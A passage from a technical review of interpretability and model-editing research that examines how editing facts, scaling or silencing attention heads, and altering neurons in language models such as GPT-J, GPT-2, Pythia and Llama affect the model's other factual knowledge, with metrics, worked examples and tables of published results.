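On GPT-J, scores of about 80% fell to between 33% and 54%, and constrained fine-tuning replaced MEMIT as the best-scoring editor. The unedited model also lost 20 points, probably because it tends to repeat a recently mentioned answer, so editing doesn't explain the whole drop. ROME lost 46 points, so about 26 are attributable to the edit, far more than the 4 points by which ROME trailed the unedited model on the original benchmark.

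Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also wanted to register changes like edit B, in which probability moves to a token that is neither the old answer nor the new one. Their Neighborhood KL Divergence compares the whole next-token distribution of the unedited model, $P$, with that of the edited model, $P^*$:

$$\text{NKL} = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}$$

The sum covers every token $w$ in the vocabulary, and the result is averaged over the neighbourhood prompts. The divergence is zero when the edit changes nothing. In the Montesquieu example, edit A gives 0.60 log(0.60/0.30) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.35), or about 0.32 with natural logarithms, and edit B gives about 0.28. By this measure the two edits look similarly harmful, though only A fails the Neighborhood Score. On GPT-J, placing the edited fact in the prompt multiplied the divergence by about 5 for ROME and 11 for MEMIT, but by only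 1.6 for constrained fine-tuning.

The published KL values seem to be on a different scale from the formula. On GPT-2 XL with the edited fact in the prompt, the average gap in probability between the right token and the inserted one was 0.08 without an edit and −0.38 after ROME. A shift that large requires a KL divergence of at least 0.1, but the reported value is 0.000033. Averaging over the roughly 50,000 tokens of the vocabulary, instead of summing, would explain the difference. The values are comparable across the editors in that study, but not with KL figures from other studies.

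Someone testing a fix could use this idea by putting the target question and its corrected answer before other questions. The unedited control matters even more here, because scaling a head can change how much the model copies from its prompt, as it did when Yu, Merullo and Pavlick scaled down their memory head. A lower score could mean worse recall, more copying, or both. Running the same questions with and without the added text, on both the original and the fixed model, would help separate the two effects.

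### Comparing the model with itself

All the scores so far, except the KL divergence, rely on an answer key. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, January 2026) argues that this makes them unreliable. The key may not match the model's answer before the edit, in which case a wrong answer afterwards isn't evidence of damage. A question can also have several acceptable answers, such as "MIT" and "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". And some scores reward the model for completing familiar phrases, since almost any model will follow "Massachusetts" with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question.

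One test compared an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers with the answer key on 2,000 zsRE locality questions. A second model, acting as judge, found that they agreed on only about 33% of questions. Even on those, the exact wording of the key was Llama's top choice at every token just 0.5% of the time. On the other 67%, Llama still scored 37.6% on a more lenient measure, the share of the key's tokens it predicted correctly when given the preceding ones (teacher forcing).

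Their alternative is to ask how far the edited model's output has moved from the original's on the same question. One measure is the KL divergence at the last token of the question. The other is top-$k$ overlap, the share of the original model's $k$ most probable next tokens that are still among the edited model's top $k$:

$$\text{overlap}_k(q) = \frac{|S_k(q,\theta) \cap S_k(q,\theta^*)|}{k}$$

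Here $S_k(q,\theta)$ is the set of top $k$ tokens for question $q$ under the original weights $\theta$, and $\theta^*$ are the edited weights. Overlap has the advantage of being a percentage, but it depends on $k$. After edit B, the top token for Montesquieu changed from French to Latin, so the top-1 overlap is 0%. The top two tokens are still French and Latin, but in reverse order, so the top-2 overlap is 100%.

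Liu and colleagues compared the measures by inserting 2,000 facts into Llama-3 at once with MEMIT. MEMIT penalizes changes to the edited layers' outputs on unrelated text, and they varied the strength of this penalty by a factor of 10,000. The results below are for a version of COUNTERFACT designed for inserting many facts.

| Penalty | Right answer beats inserted one | Exact match with answer key | KL divergence | Top-1 overlap |
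|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 89.3% | 21.3% | 0 | 100% |
| 100 times the usual | 89.7% | 22.2% | 0.015 | 95.4% |
| Usual | 87.7% | 23.4% | 0.431 | 76.8% |
| One hundredth of the usual | 87.1% | 23.0% | 0.552 | 74.1% |

The first score, a version of the Neighborhood Score, hardly changes, and the exact-match score is lowest for the unedited model. But at the usual setting, the model's most probable next token changes on nearly a quarter of the questions.

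The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. WISE, one of ten editors compared, left the top token unchanged on 97.7% of these questions, against 76.8% for MEMIT, but its answer-key score was lower, at 83.4% against 87.7%. WISE changed fewer top tokens partly because it inserted only 18.0% of its target facts, against 97.4% for MEMIT.

These results are a good argument against relying on an answer key alone, but the comparison somewhat favours the new measures. The penalty limits how much the edited layers' outputs change, so a measure of change will naturally follow the penalty more closely than a measure of correctness will. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty's strength doesn't fully determine how many other facts the model retains. They also note that one token position doesn't represent a whole answer. If the top token at the start of a sentence switches from "The" to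 "It", that counts as a change even if the fact that follows is the same.

KL divergence and top-$k$ overlap are good at detecting that a fix has changed the model's output on other facts, but they don't distinguish damage from improvement. If scaling a head corrects the model's wrong answer for a neighbour's capital, both metrics count the change against the fix. Researchers still need an answer key to tell whether the output got better or worse.

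### Other facts about the same subject

Neighbourhood prompts vary the subject and keep the relation. A separate group of tests keeps the subject and varies the relation. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits, each with questions about related facts. Four of its six criteria check for changes that ought to happen. If the model learns that the musician Prince has a new sibling, for instance, it should also list Prince as a sibling of that person. The other two check for damage:

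- Preservation: where a relation can have several answers, adding one should not remove the others. After the editor gives Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, the model should still name Tyka Nelson as his sister.
- Relation Specificity: facts that don't depend on the edit should stay the same. Prince's mother should not change.

The distinction between the two groups of criteria also matters when evaluating a fix. Suppose a model wrongly gives Chicago as Prince's home city and therefore gives the same city for his band. Correcting Prince's city should change the band's too, but a test that treats every change as damage would penalise the fix for this.

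Newer editors still do badly on Relation Specificity. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied 839 RippleEdits edits to Llama-3 8B, ten requests at a time. ROME scored 36.1%, MEMIT 43.5% and AlphaEdit, a more recent method designed to leave unrelated knowledge untouched, 55.7%. Their own method scored 72.4%. These scores include the accumulated effect of hundreds of edits, so they probably overstate the damage from a single edit.

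COUNTERFACT and most of RippleEdits insert false facts, whereas a fix aims to correct a real error. HalluEditBench is closer to that purpose. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, turned facts from Wikidata into questions, kept only those a given model answered wrongly, and sampled about 2,000 for each of three models: Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-v0.3-7B. An editor then had to insert the true answer. The locality score is the share of answers to other questions about the subject that the edit leaves unchanged. For example, if the model wrongly names OpenAI's former chief scientist as the current one, a locality question could be "Who is OpenAI's chief executive?"

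Five of the seven methods, including ROME and MEMIT, scored below 40% overall on both Llama3-8B and Mistral, meaning that correcting one fact about a subject changed more than 60% of the answers to the other questions about it. The two better methods were a form of fine-tuning, which scored around 80% on Mistral, and in-context editing, which scored 60% on Llama3-8B. In-context editing puts the correct fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, so its score gives some idea of how often these answers change without any damage to the weights. Scores also varied by subject area, with in-context editing keeping nearly 80% of answers about places but only about 50% of those about art.

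The locality score counts unchanged answers, whether right or wrong, so it doesn't directly measure how many correct answers the model lost. Some of the changes could be improvements, but probably not many, because the edits had nothing to do with those questions.

Neighbourhood tests can miss this kind of damage completely. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) used MEMIT to make the same total number of edits to GPT-J with one, two or three edits per subject. Fewer edits survived when more of them shared a subject, yet the Neighborhood Success rate and perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, stayed the same. This fits the overlap formula from the previous section. ROME and MEMIT compute a subject's key from its last token, so two facts about LeBron James have nearly identical keys, and Duan and colleagues found the similarity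 between such keys to be close to 1. A later edit therefore changes the earlier fact almost as much as the one it targets.

Duan and colleagues' experiment shows only that later edits damage earlier edits, not that they damage facts the model learned in training, though the keys would be just as similar in that case. They took the edits from COUNTERFACT, which has only 1.1 records per subject on average. That was too few for a fuller study, so they built a benchmark with 4.9.

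### Choosing neighbours for a component

An edit to "Poland, capital" has fairly clear neighbours to check, namely other subjects with the same answer and other facts about Poland. When a fix scales an attention head, there is no single edited fact, and the target facts may span dozens of subjects and relations. The Neighborhood Score is undefined here because there is no inserted answer $o^*$ to compare with the right one. A researcher can use the strongest competing answer instead, but that answer may change after the fix, as it did in edit B.

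The neighbours therefore have to be chosen by how the component affects them. One way is to use the lead formula from the previous section, counting a correct answer as at risk if its predicted lead is negative at the chosen α. Computing the original lead and the component's direct contribution to it takes one forward pass of the unmodified model per question.

Research on model editing supports choosing neighbours by the model's internal representations instead of by topic. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that side effects come mainly from correlations in the model's latent space, the space of its internal vectors. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes a similar finding, that facts with similar embeddings are more exposed to side effects. Huang, Liu and colleagues measured this for five editing methods on GPT-J. Correct facts broke more often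 when their keys lay close to the edited fact's key, and more often still where many preserved facts crowded together. They stress that these are correlations, since they did not randomly assign how close the facts were.

For a head, the relevant quantity is how far its own output moves each answer's lead, which general similarity between subjects doesn't quite capture. Portugal and Poland may have similar vectors in a middle layer while the head produces very different outputs for them, and the head may affect two unrelated subjects in the same way.

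The formula leaves out everything that happens in later layers, including self-repair, so a set of neighbours chosen this way will miss some of the damage. A careful test would add at least three other groups of questions:

- the same relation for other subjects, because relation heads raise the scores of many capitals at once;
- other relations for the target subjects, because subject heads respond to a subject whatever the question;
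- a random sample of unrelated facts.

The random sample was a poor test for ROME, whose effect is concentrated near one subject. It is a better test for a scaled attention head, which may be active on almost any factual question. Automatic tools may help with interventions that fall between these two. *RippleBench*, by Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues, describes a tool that uses Wikipedia to generate question sets for any targeted intervention, not only edits to a single fact. Its example is a model that does worse on questions about allergies after its knowledge of virology is removed.

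### Repair rate and break rate

The simplest useful summary of a fix's effects is a count of how answers changed. The repair rate $r$ is the share of wrong answers that the fix makes right, and the break rate $b$ is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Suppose a model answers 7,000 of 10,000 questions correctly, and a fix has a repair rate of 20% and a break rate of 10%. The fix repairs 600 answers and breaks 700, so the model ends up with 100 fewer correct answers.

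| | Right after the fix | Wrong after the fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 6,300 | 700 | 7,000 |
| Wrong before | 600 | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| Total | 6,900 | 3,100 | 10,000 |

The fix repairs 600 answers and breaks 700. A researcher who tests only the 3,000 questions the model originally got wrong would report that the fix corrected a fifth of its errors. A researcher who looks only at overall accuracy would see a drop from 70% to 69% and might conclude that the fix did almost nothing, though 1,300 answers changed between right and wrong.

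If $a$ is the model's accuracy before the fix, the net change in accuracy is $r(1-a) - ba$, so a fix helps only when

$$\frac{r}{b} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

For a fix to raise overall accuracy, its repair rate has to be more than 2.33 times its break rate if the model starts at 70% accuracy, and more than nine times if it starts at 90%. The same fix is harder to justify on a more accurate model because there are fewer errors to repair and more right answers to lose.

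The hallucination study by Yu, Cao and colleagues can be put on the same scale in this way. Its results for Pythia amount to a repair rate of 22.6% and a break rate of 1.5% for the five worked examples, and 23.8% and 33.5% for DoLa. In a model with 7,000 right answers and 3,000 wrong ones, the worked examples would add a net 573 right answers and DoLa would lose a net 1,631.

The closest published measure from knowledge editing is the Negative Ripple Rate, defined by Huang, Liu and colleagues. It counts the facts an edit should have left unchanged that the model got right before the edit and wrong after it. Across five editors on GPT-J, the rate averaged 64.7%, ranging from 54.5% for the best method to 71.2% for the worst. As they write the formula, the denominator is all the facts that should have stayed unchanged, including those the model got wrong before the edit. A break rate divides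 only by the facts the model got right before the edit, so it would be the same or higher. If GPT-J had known 80% of the facts, a Negative Ripple Rate of 64.7% would correspond to a break rate of about 81%.

Counting only answers that were right before the fix removes one of Liu and colleagues' objections, because it excludes facts the model never knew. Their objection about wording still applies, so the grader has to accept equivalent answers. A grader that requires an exact string would mark most of Llama-3's correct zsRE answers as wrong, and would then count a change of phrasing as a repair or a break.

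Some answers will also flip for reasons that have little to do with the component. In HalluEditBench, the models got every target question wrong before editing, but they got some rephrased versions right. Such answers are close to the borderline, and almost any disturbance might flip them in either direction. A sensible control is to scale a randomly chosen component so that it changes the residual stream by the same amount, then subtract the resulting repair and break rates. Without this control, some of the 20% repair rate could be noise that any intervention would produce.

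The break rate also depends on the mix of questions. The 700 broken answers in the example could be 40% of 1,000 at-risk neighbours plus 5% of 6,000 other questions. Testing only the neighbours would then give a break rate of 40%, compared with 5% for the other questions alone. Both rates are correct, so a study should report them separately and say how common each kind of question is in the intended use.

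Finally, small test sets can't show whether a fix does more good than harm. If the questions are independent, the net loss of 100 in the example has a standard error of about 33, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 1,000 questions and the same rates, the net loss would be 10 with a standard error of about 10.5, and the study could easily find a net gain instead.

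## What happens to other facts when attention heads are turned up or down?

Most research on scaling single attention heads has used one kind of prompt, which states something false, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asks for the fact. The model can either repeat the statement or answer from memory. Three linked studies used prompts like this between 2023 and 2025. The last found that a boost that helps a model resist a false statement also makes it worse at repeating a true one.

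### A memory head with a geographic vocabulary

To find their memory head, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick took 200 prompts about capitals, half of which Pythia-1.4b had answered from memory and half from the prompt. They used direct logit attribution to measure how strongly each of the model's 384 heads favoured the memorised city over the one in the prompt. Several heads consistently favoured the memorised city, so they tried a range of α values on these and kept the head with the strongest effect. Setting α to −0.7 for this head made the model repeat the false capital most of the time. Turning the head up added only a few correct answers.

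Turning the head down also changed the form of the answers. Before the change, 7,961 of the 62,992 replies began with "The capital of [country] is", the wording of the false statement. Afterwards 57,440 did, and 92% of those named the in-context city. Many of the original stray answers had only repeated the country's name, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda". Yu, Merullo and Pavlick suggest that turning the head down makes the model copy more from the prompt, though they did not test this. If they are right, the head may contribute more to suppressing copying than to recalling capitals.

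The researchers examined the memory head's weights to see what it writes. The product of a head's value and output matrices determines what the head adds to the residual stream for each token it attends to. Singular value decomposition splits this product into directions, and the unembedding matrix shows which tokens each direction promotes most. One direction in the memory head promoted "Italian", "Italy", "Giovanni", "pasta" and "Naples", and another promoted "Japan", "Singapore", "Taiwan" and "Tokyo". Others promoted little more than pairs of letters, such as "WA" and "WS". A head that favours the in-context answer showed no common theme. The researchers concluded that the memory head carries geographic information and not a general signal for truth. Truthfulness steering, covered later with fluency and general ability, tries to use such a signal.

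They attribute the same setting's failure on COUNTERFACT to the geographic vocabulary, since the answers there also include companies, people and dates. This could explain why the scaling didn't help with questions about computer chips, but not why more of the answers came from neither the prompt nor the model's memory. For that to happen, the head must also have been writing something on those prompts that mattered to the answer, or that did harm once α reversed it.

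A readable vocabulary is also an unreliable guide to which facts a head affects. Head 11 in layer 11 had a similar effect on the capitals task, but the researchers could not identify a theme in its directions.

### Boosting two or three attention values

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) got a much larger gain in factual answers from a smaller change. They built prompts from COUNTERFACT in the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". For each model, GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, they sampled 10,000 prompts that the model completed correctly without the false sentence. With the false sentence, the true answer ranked above the false one in only 4% of prompts for GPT-2 and 30% for Pythia.

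In GPT-2, head 7 of layer 10 and head 10 of layer 11 supplied almost 70% of the attention heads' total push towards the true answer (such as "Apple" for the maker of the iPhone) and away from the false one ("Google"). Both heads attended mainly to the false answer and lowered its logit, by 1.13 and 1.05 on average, more than any other head in the model. Neither did much to raise the logit of the true answer.

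Ortu and colleagues then multiplied the attention weight from the last position to the false answer by 5 in each head. Factual answers rose from 4% to about 50%, although the change altered only two of the model's 33,264 attention values. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three weights in three heads raised factual answers from 30% to about 50%.

A rough calculation shows why such a small change was enough. If each head's effect on "Google" comes entirely from attending to that word, multiplying the attention weight by 5 lowers the logit for "Google" by a further 4 × 1.13 = 4.5 through one head and 4 × 1.05 = 4.2 through the other, or 8.7 in total. This ignores normalisation and any response from later layers. The leading answers have logits of around 15, so a drop of that size can let "Apple" win even if its own logit doesn't rise.

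This means the boost weakened a competing answer that the prompt had introduced. It didn't improve the model's memory, which already included who developed the iPhone. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick may have gained so little from turning up an attention head because they scaled its output from every position. Ortu and colleagues list their more focused change as one possible reason for the difference, along with their broader range of topics and the wording of their prompts. Every prompt they tested contained a false statement, so their results don't show what the same boost would do to a true one.

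### The cost when the prompt is right

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, reproduced most of these results and then tested that case. They wanted to know whether the heads suppress tokens that the model treats as false or suppress the copying of any token, true or false. McDougall and colleagues had earlier described head 7 of layer 10 as doing the latter, which researchers call copy suppression.

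Campregher and colleagues replaced each false answer with the true one, so that the prompt became, in effect, "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Accuracy fell steadily as α rose, although turning up a head that suppresses only falsehoods should not affect the answer to this prompt. GPT-2's accuracy was below 90% at α = 5 and below 70% at α = 10. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at α = 10, and most of its misses were "the" or "also". The test checked only one token, and some of those replies might have gone on to name the right answer, so the Pythia figure probably overstates the damage somewhat.

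The result fits the arithmetic above. The heads lower the logit of whatever answer the prompt has stated, which in these prompts is "Apple".

Whether the boost raises overall accuracy depends on how often prompts state falsehoods. At α = 10, GPT-2 gains about 49 percentage points on prompts that state a falsehood. It loses at least 30 points on prompts that state a truth, assuming it would otherwise repeat a true statement almost every time. The boost then raises overall accuracy only if more than about 38% of the statements in prompts are false. At α = 5, the gain is 46 points and the loss is at least 10, so the threshold is about 18% or higher. Few uses are likely to reach even 18%, because people usually put a document in a prompt on the assumption that most of it is accurate.

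The gain on false statements may also not be an improvement. A user who writes "Redefine" presumably wants the model to accept the new answer. Campregher and colleagues tried nine other openings, including "Repeat" and "Pretend the following is true". The heads varied a little in strength but kept favouring the same answers. Boosting them would therefore probably make the model worse at accepting a premise when asked to.

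The gain was also uneven across facts. In 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contained the right answer, as "Apple A5" contains "Apple". With the boost at α = 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the others. On those others, 45% of its answers were neither the true one nor the false one, although the model had known all of these facts when the prompt contained no false statement. Pythia-6.9B did better on prompts without the answer in the subject's name, where factual answers rose from about 30% to about 40%.

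None of these tests includes a plain question with no statement in front of it. The change boosts the weight on the stated answer, so it has nothing to act on when no answer is stated. Scaling the whole head, however, can also suppress other words. That could matter for questions with several right answers, where models promote all the answers while suppressing the ones they have already given. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) reports that most heads contribute to both promotion and suppression, so a change meant to adjust one would probably disturb the other.

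### How far α can go

Campregher and colleagues also varied α from 0 to 100 and reworded the prompts. The table shows how many of GPT-2's 10,000 answers were true. In the middle column, the statement and the question have the same wording. In the last column, the statement reads "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google", and the question is unchanged.

| α | Same wording | Different wording |
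|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 506 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 412 | 2,186 |
| 2 | 1,377 | 4,895 |
| 5 | 5,032 | 7,651 |
| 10 | 5,274 | 5,427 |
| 100 | 70 | 9 |

The best α depends on whether the two sentences have the same pattern. Across nine combinations of sentence patterns, α = 10 always did better than α = 5 when the patterns matched, and always did worse when they differed. Campregher and colleagues suggest that matching sentences make the model more inclined to copy, so preventing it takes a larger α. Tuning α on the matching prompts would therefore lead a researcher to choose 10, which gives 2,224 fewer true answers on the reworded prompts than 5 does. Ortu and colleagues chose 5 for the matching prompts, but the two settings performed similarly there.

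At α = 100, true answers fell to between 2 and 70 in 10,000 in all nine combinations. By the same rough calculation as before, this setting would lower the stated answer's logit by more than 200. Normalisation would then greatly shrink everything else in the residual stream, including the information that distinguishes "Apple" from any other word.

As a control, Campregher and colleagues boosted randomly chosen heads from the same layers of GPT-2, using four random seeds. Up to α = 10, the model mostly kept repeating the false statement, so the gain in true answers depends on the heads that Ortu and colleagues identified. Above 10, boosting random heads also began to produce answers that were neither true nor the one in the prompt. The harm to true statements at α = 5 and 10 therefore looks like an effect of the chosen heads, while the collapse at 100 is closer to what any head would cause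 if amplified that strongly.

### Heads that matter for only some kinds of answer

Campregher and colleagues then sorted the prompts by category and measured how strongly each head favoured the false answer over the true one within each. In GPT-2, the category of the answer mattered far more than the category of the subject. The influential heads varied in strength across categories but always favoured the same side. In Pythia-6.9B, some heads had a large effect in one category and almost none in another. The table lists five of these heads and the kind of word each one's weights promote.

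| Head in Pythia-6.9B | Effect by answer category | Words it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, head 17 | Favours the false answer for organisations | No clear theme, nothing geographic |
| Layer 19, head 31 | Favours the false answer for locations and languages | Some US places, some materials |
| Layer 20, head 18 | Favours the true answer for locations and languages | Places and languages |
| Layer 21, head 7 | Favours the true answer for organisations | Food, clothing and hobbies |
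| Layer 24, head 5 | Favours the false answer for locations and the true one for languages | Mostly English-speaking Commonwealth countries |

These are the heads' direct contributions to the logits at normal strength. Campregher and colleagues did not scale heads separately for each category, so the effects of a fix on each category are inferred. Layer 20, head 18 is one of the three heads that Ortu and colleagues boosted, and boosting it should have little effect when the answer is a company. Turning up layer 24, head 5 should make the model less likely to accept false statements about languages but more likely to accept false statements about places.

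This last problem is easy to miss. Averaged over the whole dataset, the effect of layer 24, head 5 is only 0.03 in favour of the false answer, but its effect on individual prompts has a standard deviation of 0.78. The head would rank near the bottom by average contribution, and testing a fix on mixed questions might show no net change even though two groups of answers had moved in opposite directions.

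A head's effect only loosely matches its vocabulary. Places and languages fit the role of layer 20, head 18 well, but food and clothing have no obvious connection with organisations. Campregher and colleagues tentatively conclude that heads become more specialised by category in larger models. They compared only two models, from different families, and say that confirming this would require testing several sizes within one family.

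In a second reproduction, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski and Thakur (2025) repeated the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and found much less specialisation among its heads. They also report that the head intervention is ineffective for subject areas that are rare in the original dataset, and that its effect varies with the architecture, the prompt's structure and the task. These results could be consistent with those of Campregher and colleagues, since a model could spread the competition between true and false answers over many heads while each head still handled only some categories. But these differences make it harder to carry a fix over from GPT-2 to a newer model.

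### Silencing every head that serves a relation

All three studies of conflicting answers changed a few heads at most. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) removed dozens at once and used plain recall questions with no false statement.

Their method identifies what a head does from its weights alone. For any pair of tokens, the weights give a score for how strongly the head promotes the second when it attends to the first. To measure how well a head maps countries to their capitals, they took a list of known pairs, such as Bulgaria and Sofia, and counted how often the capital was among the tokens the head promoted most for that country (the top ten in GPT-2 XL and the Pythia models). They then silenced heads in order of this count, setting their outputs to zero at the last position of prompts like "The capital of Bulgaria is".

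In GPT-2 XL, removing 38 of the model's 1,200 heads cut accuracy on capitals from 88% to zero, while accuracy on the control task, which needed other relations, went from 71% to 72%. But for the relation between an object and its broader class, as in "A tiger is a kind of animal", removing 99 heads cut accuracy from 71% to 32% and also cut accuracy on the control task from 71% to 41%, a relative loss of 42%. Removing the same number of random heads left accuracy on the object task almost unchanged, at 70%, so the number of missing heads can't fully explain the losses.

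The larger models give a more reassuring picture. The table shows accuracy before and after the removals, averaged where there were several control tasks.

| Model | Capitals | Control for capitals | Object classes | Control for object classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 88% → 0% | 71% → 72% | 71% → 32% | 71% → 41% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 97% → 0% | 100% → 100% | 78% → 37% | 71% → 71% |
| Pythia 12B | 97% → 0% | 89% → 90% | 78% → 39% | 90% → 87% |
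| Llama-3.1 8B | 89% → 22% | 87% → 87% | 74% → 66% | 79% → 77% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 84% → 29% | 93% → 94% | 79% → 76% | 88% → 85% |

The control tasks lost more than three points in only one of these ten cases, GPT-2 XL's object classes. One likely reason is that heads in smaller models tend to do more jobs. Elhelo and Geva sorted relations into four broad categories, such as knowledge and translation. In GPT-2 XL, 38% of the heads that performed at least one relation worked in more than one category, compared with 20% in the two Pythia models and 11% in the two Llama models. In the Llama models, though, removing the object-class heads also had little effect on the object task, so the lack of damage to the control tasks is weak evidence that those heads are specific to it.

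Removing heads for other relations caused wider damage, even in larger models. In Llama-3.1 8B, removing 150 heads that help give a word's first letter cut average accuracy on five control tasks from 96% to 67%. The standard deviation across those tasks was 33 points, so accuracy must have dropped sharply on some and barely changed on others. In Pythia 12B, removing 150 heads that turn adjectives into comparatives, such as "big" into "bigger", cut control-task accuracy from 92% to 63%. Elhelo and Geva capped removals at 150 heads in both models, but the capitals test in Llama-3.1 8B needed only 19.

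The choice of control tasks probably makes the damage look narrower than it is. Elhelo and Geva accepted a relation as a control only if fewer than 15% of the removed heads also served it, and only if the model was about as accurate on it as on the target task. This rule suited their purpose of checking that the method had labelled the heads correctly, but it excludes the relations most at risk from a fix, which are the ones that share heads with the target. In GPT-2 XL, no relation qualified as a control for country-to-language, where removing 148 heads cut accuracy from 96% to 8%. Someone testing a fix would want to know whether those heads also matter for capitals. The question sets were also small, with 43 capitals and 65 object classes for GPT-2 XL, so differences of one or two points could come from a single question.

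### Newer removal experiments

This evidence suggests that removing heads should do narrow damage when the heads are few and serve a well-defined type of question. The clearest case since then is in *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025), which describes "temporal heads" that models use for facts tied to a particular date. Ablating them in three models made answers to questions about such facts worse, often because the model gave an answer from the wrong time. Recall of facts that don't change, such as the colour of the inside of a fruit, was barely affected. Scores on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, and on a maths test fell by less than about 0.6 points.

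Phi-3-mini, the smallest of the three models, reacted most strongly, and its accuracy on unchanging facts even rose slightly. The study attributes this sensitivity to the model's small size, which fits the pattern in Elhelo and Geva's results. These experiments only silence heads to show what they do, and don't test turning up the same heads to correct an outdated answer.

How narrow the damage looks also depends on which random heads are used for comparison. Elhelo and Geva matched their random heads to the removed ones only in number, and Campregher and colleagues matched theirs only by layer. Removing a head that normally writes very little would do little harm, whatever its function. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) uses a stricter design, pairing each chosen head with a random one from the same layer whose output is of similar size and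 averaging the effect over 20 such random sets. It also selects the heads on four fifths of the data and tests them on the remaining fifth, so that chance patterns in the selection data can't inflate the result. It subtracts only what each chosen head carries from the subject's last token to the final position.

Removing attention heads can also damage another ability while leaving factual recall intact. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines the components that models use to judge answers. In Gemma-3-12B, removing three heads cut accuracy at verifying answers to MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, by 14 to 18 percentage points. Changes on two other question sets, StrategyQA and CREAK, were within the noise of a control that removed random heads. The removal did not affect plain recall, measured by having the model complete statements from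 the PopQA dataset. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the one head the study's method identified had no effect on any of the tests.

A test of factual recall alone would have missed the damage from removing those three heads, which made Gemma much worse at recognising a correct answer. When the researchers removed the whole judging circuit, including its MLPs, recall fell 13 points below the random control in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and 16 points below it in the 27-billion-parameter version, whose circuit contained no attention heads.

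## What happens to other facts when neurons or MLP outputs are changed?

Changing individual MLP neurons seems safer than changing attention heads because a neuron has no effect on prompts where it is inactive. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) suppressed or doubled the activations of small groups of neurons in BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it. They reported large effects on the chosen facts and small effects on others. Later studies have disputed both what these neurons do and how narrow their effects are.

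### Knowledge neurons

To find the neurons behind one fact, Dai and colleagues took several wordings of it, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and scored every neuron at the blank. The score adds up the change in the right answer's probability as the neuron's activation rises from zero to its normal value $\bar n_k$:

$$\text{Attr}_k = \bar n_k \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\gamma \bar n_k)}{\partial n_k}\, d\gamma = P(\bar n_k) - P(0)$$

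Here $P(n)$ is the probability of the right answer when neuron $k$ has activation $n$ and nothing else has changed. The last equality follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, so the score is how much the right answer's probability would fall if the researchers set that neuron's activation to zero. They approximated the integral in 20 steps.

For each prompt, Dai et al. (2022) kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top neuron. They then kept only those shared by most wordings of the fact, reasoning that neurons for grammar or phrasing would vary between wordings. They started with a cutoff of 70% of the wordings and adjusted it for each relation until the average fact had between two and five neurons. Over 27,738 facts in 34 relations, this left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864 in the model.

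Silencing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31.17%. The same operations on neurons chosen only for being highly active changed the probability by less than 2%. The method nearly guarantees that silencing will cause a drop, since a high score already means that silencing the neuron lowers the probability. The size of the drop and the gain from doubling are more informative.

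These percentages are relative changes in probability. A right answer's probability of 0.40 would fall to about 0.28 or rise to about 0.52. Doubling the neurons' activations would therefore correct a wrong answer only if the right answer was already almost as probable.

Two findings suggested that the neurons were specific. Pairs of facts with different relations shared only 0.09 neurons on average, although pairs with the same relation shared 1.23, or nearly a third of each fact's set. On text collected from the web, the neurons' average activation was 0.485 for passages that contained both the subject and the answer, 0.019 for passages that named only the subject, and −0.018 for random text.

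The overlap count can help show how much silencing neurons might harm other facts, but not how much doubling them might. If a neuron is on the lists for both Ireland's capital and Peru's, it supports the right answer in both cases, so silencing it should harm recall of Peru's capital and doubling it should help. Doubling harms another fact when the neuron favours a wrong answer there. Such a neuron would not be on that fact's list, because the method keeps only neurons that support the right answer.

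In a more direct test, Dai and colleagues tried to erase a whole relation. They took the 20 neurons that occurred most often among its facts and set their output weights to zero. They then measured perplexity (here, how badly the model predicted the missing answers) on that relation and on all the others.

| Erased relation | Perplexity on that relation | Perplexity on other relations |
|---|---|---|
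| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 (+106.6%) | 120.3 → 121.6 (+1.1%) |
| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 (+36.7%) | 143.6 → 149.5 (+4.2%) |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 (+128.2%) | 120.1 → 125.3 (+4.3%) |
| Work location | 58.0 → 140.0 (+141.2%) | 138.0 → 151.9 (+10.1%) |

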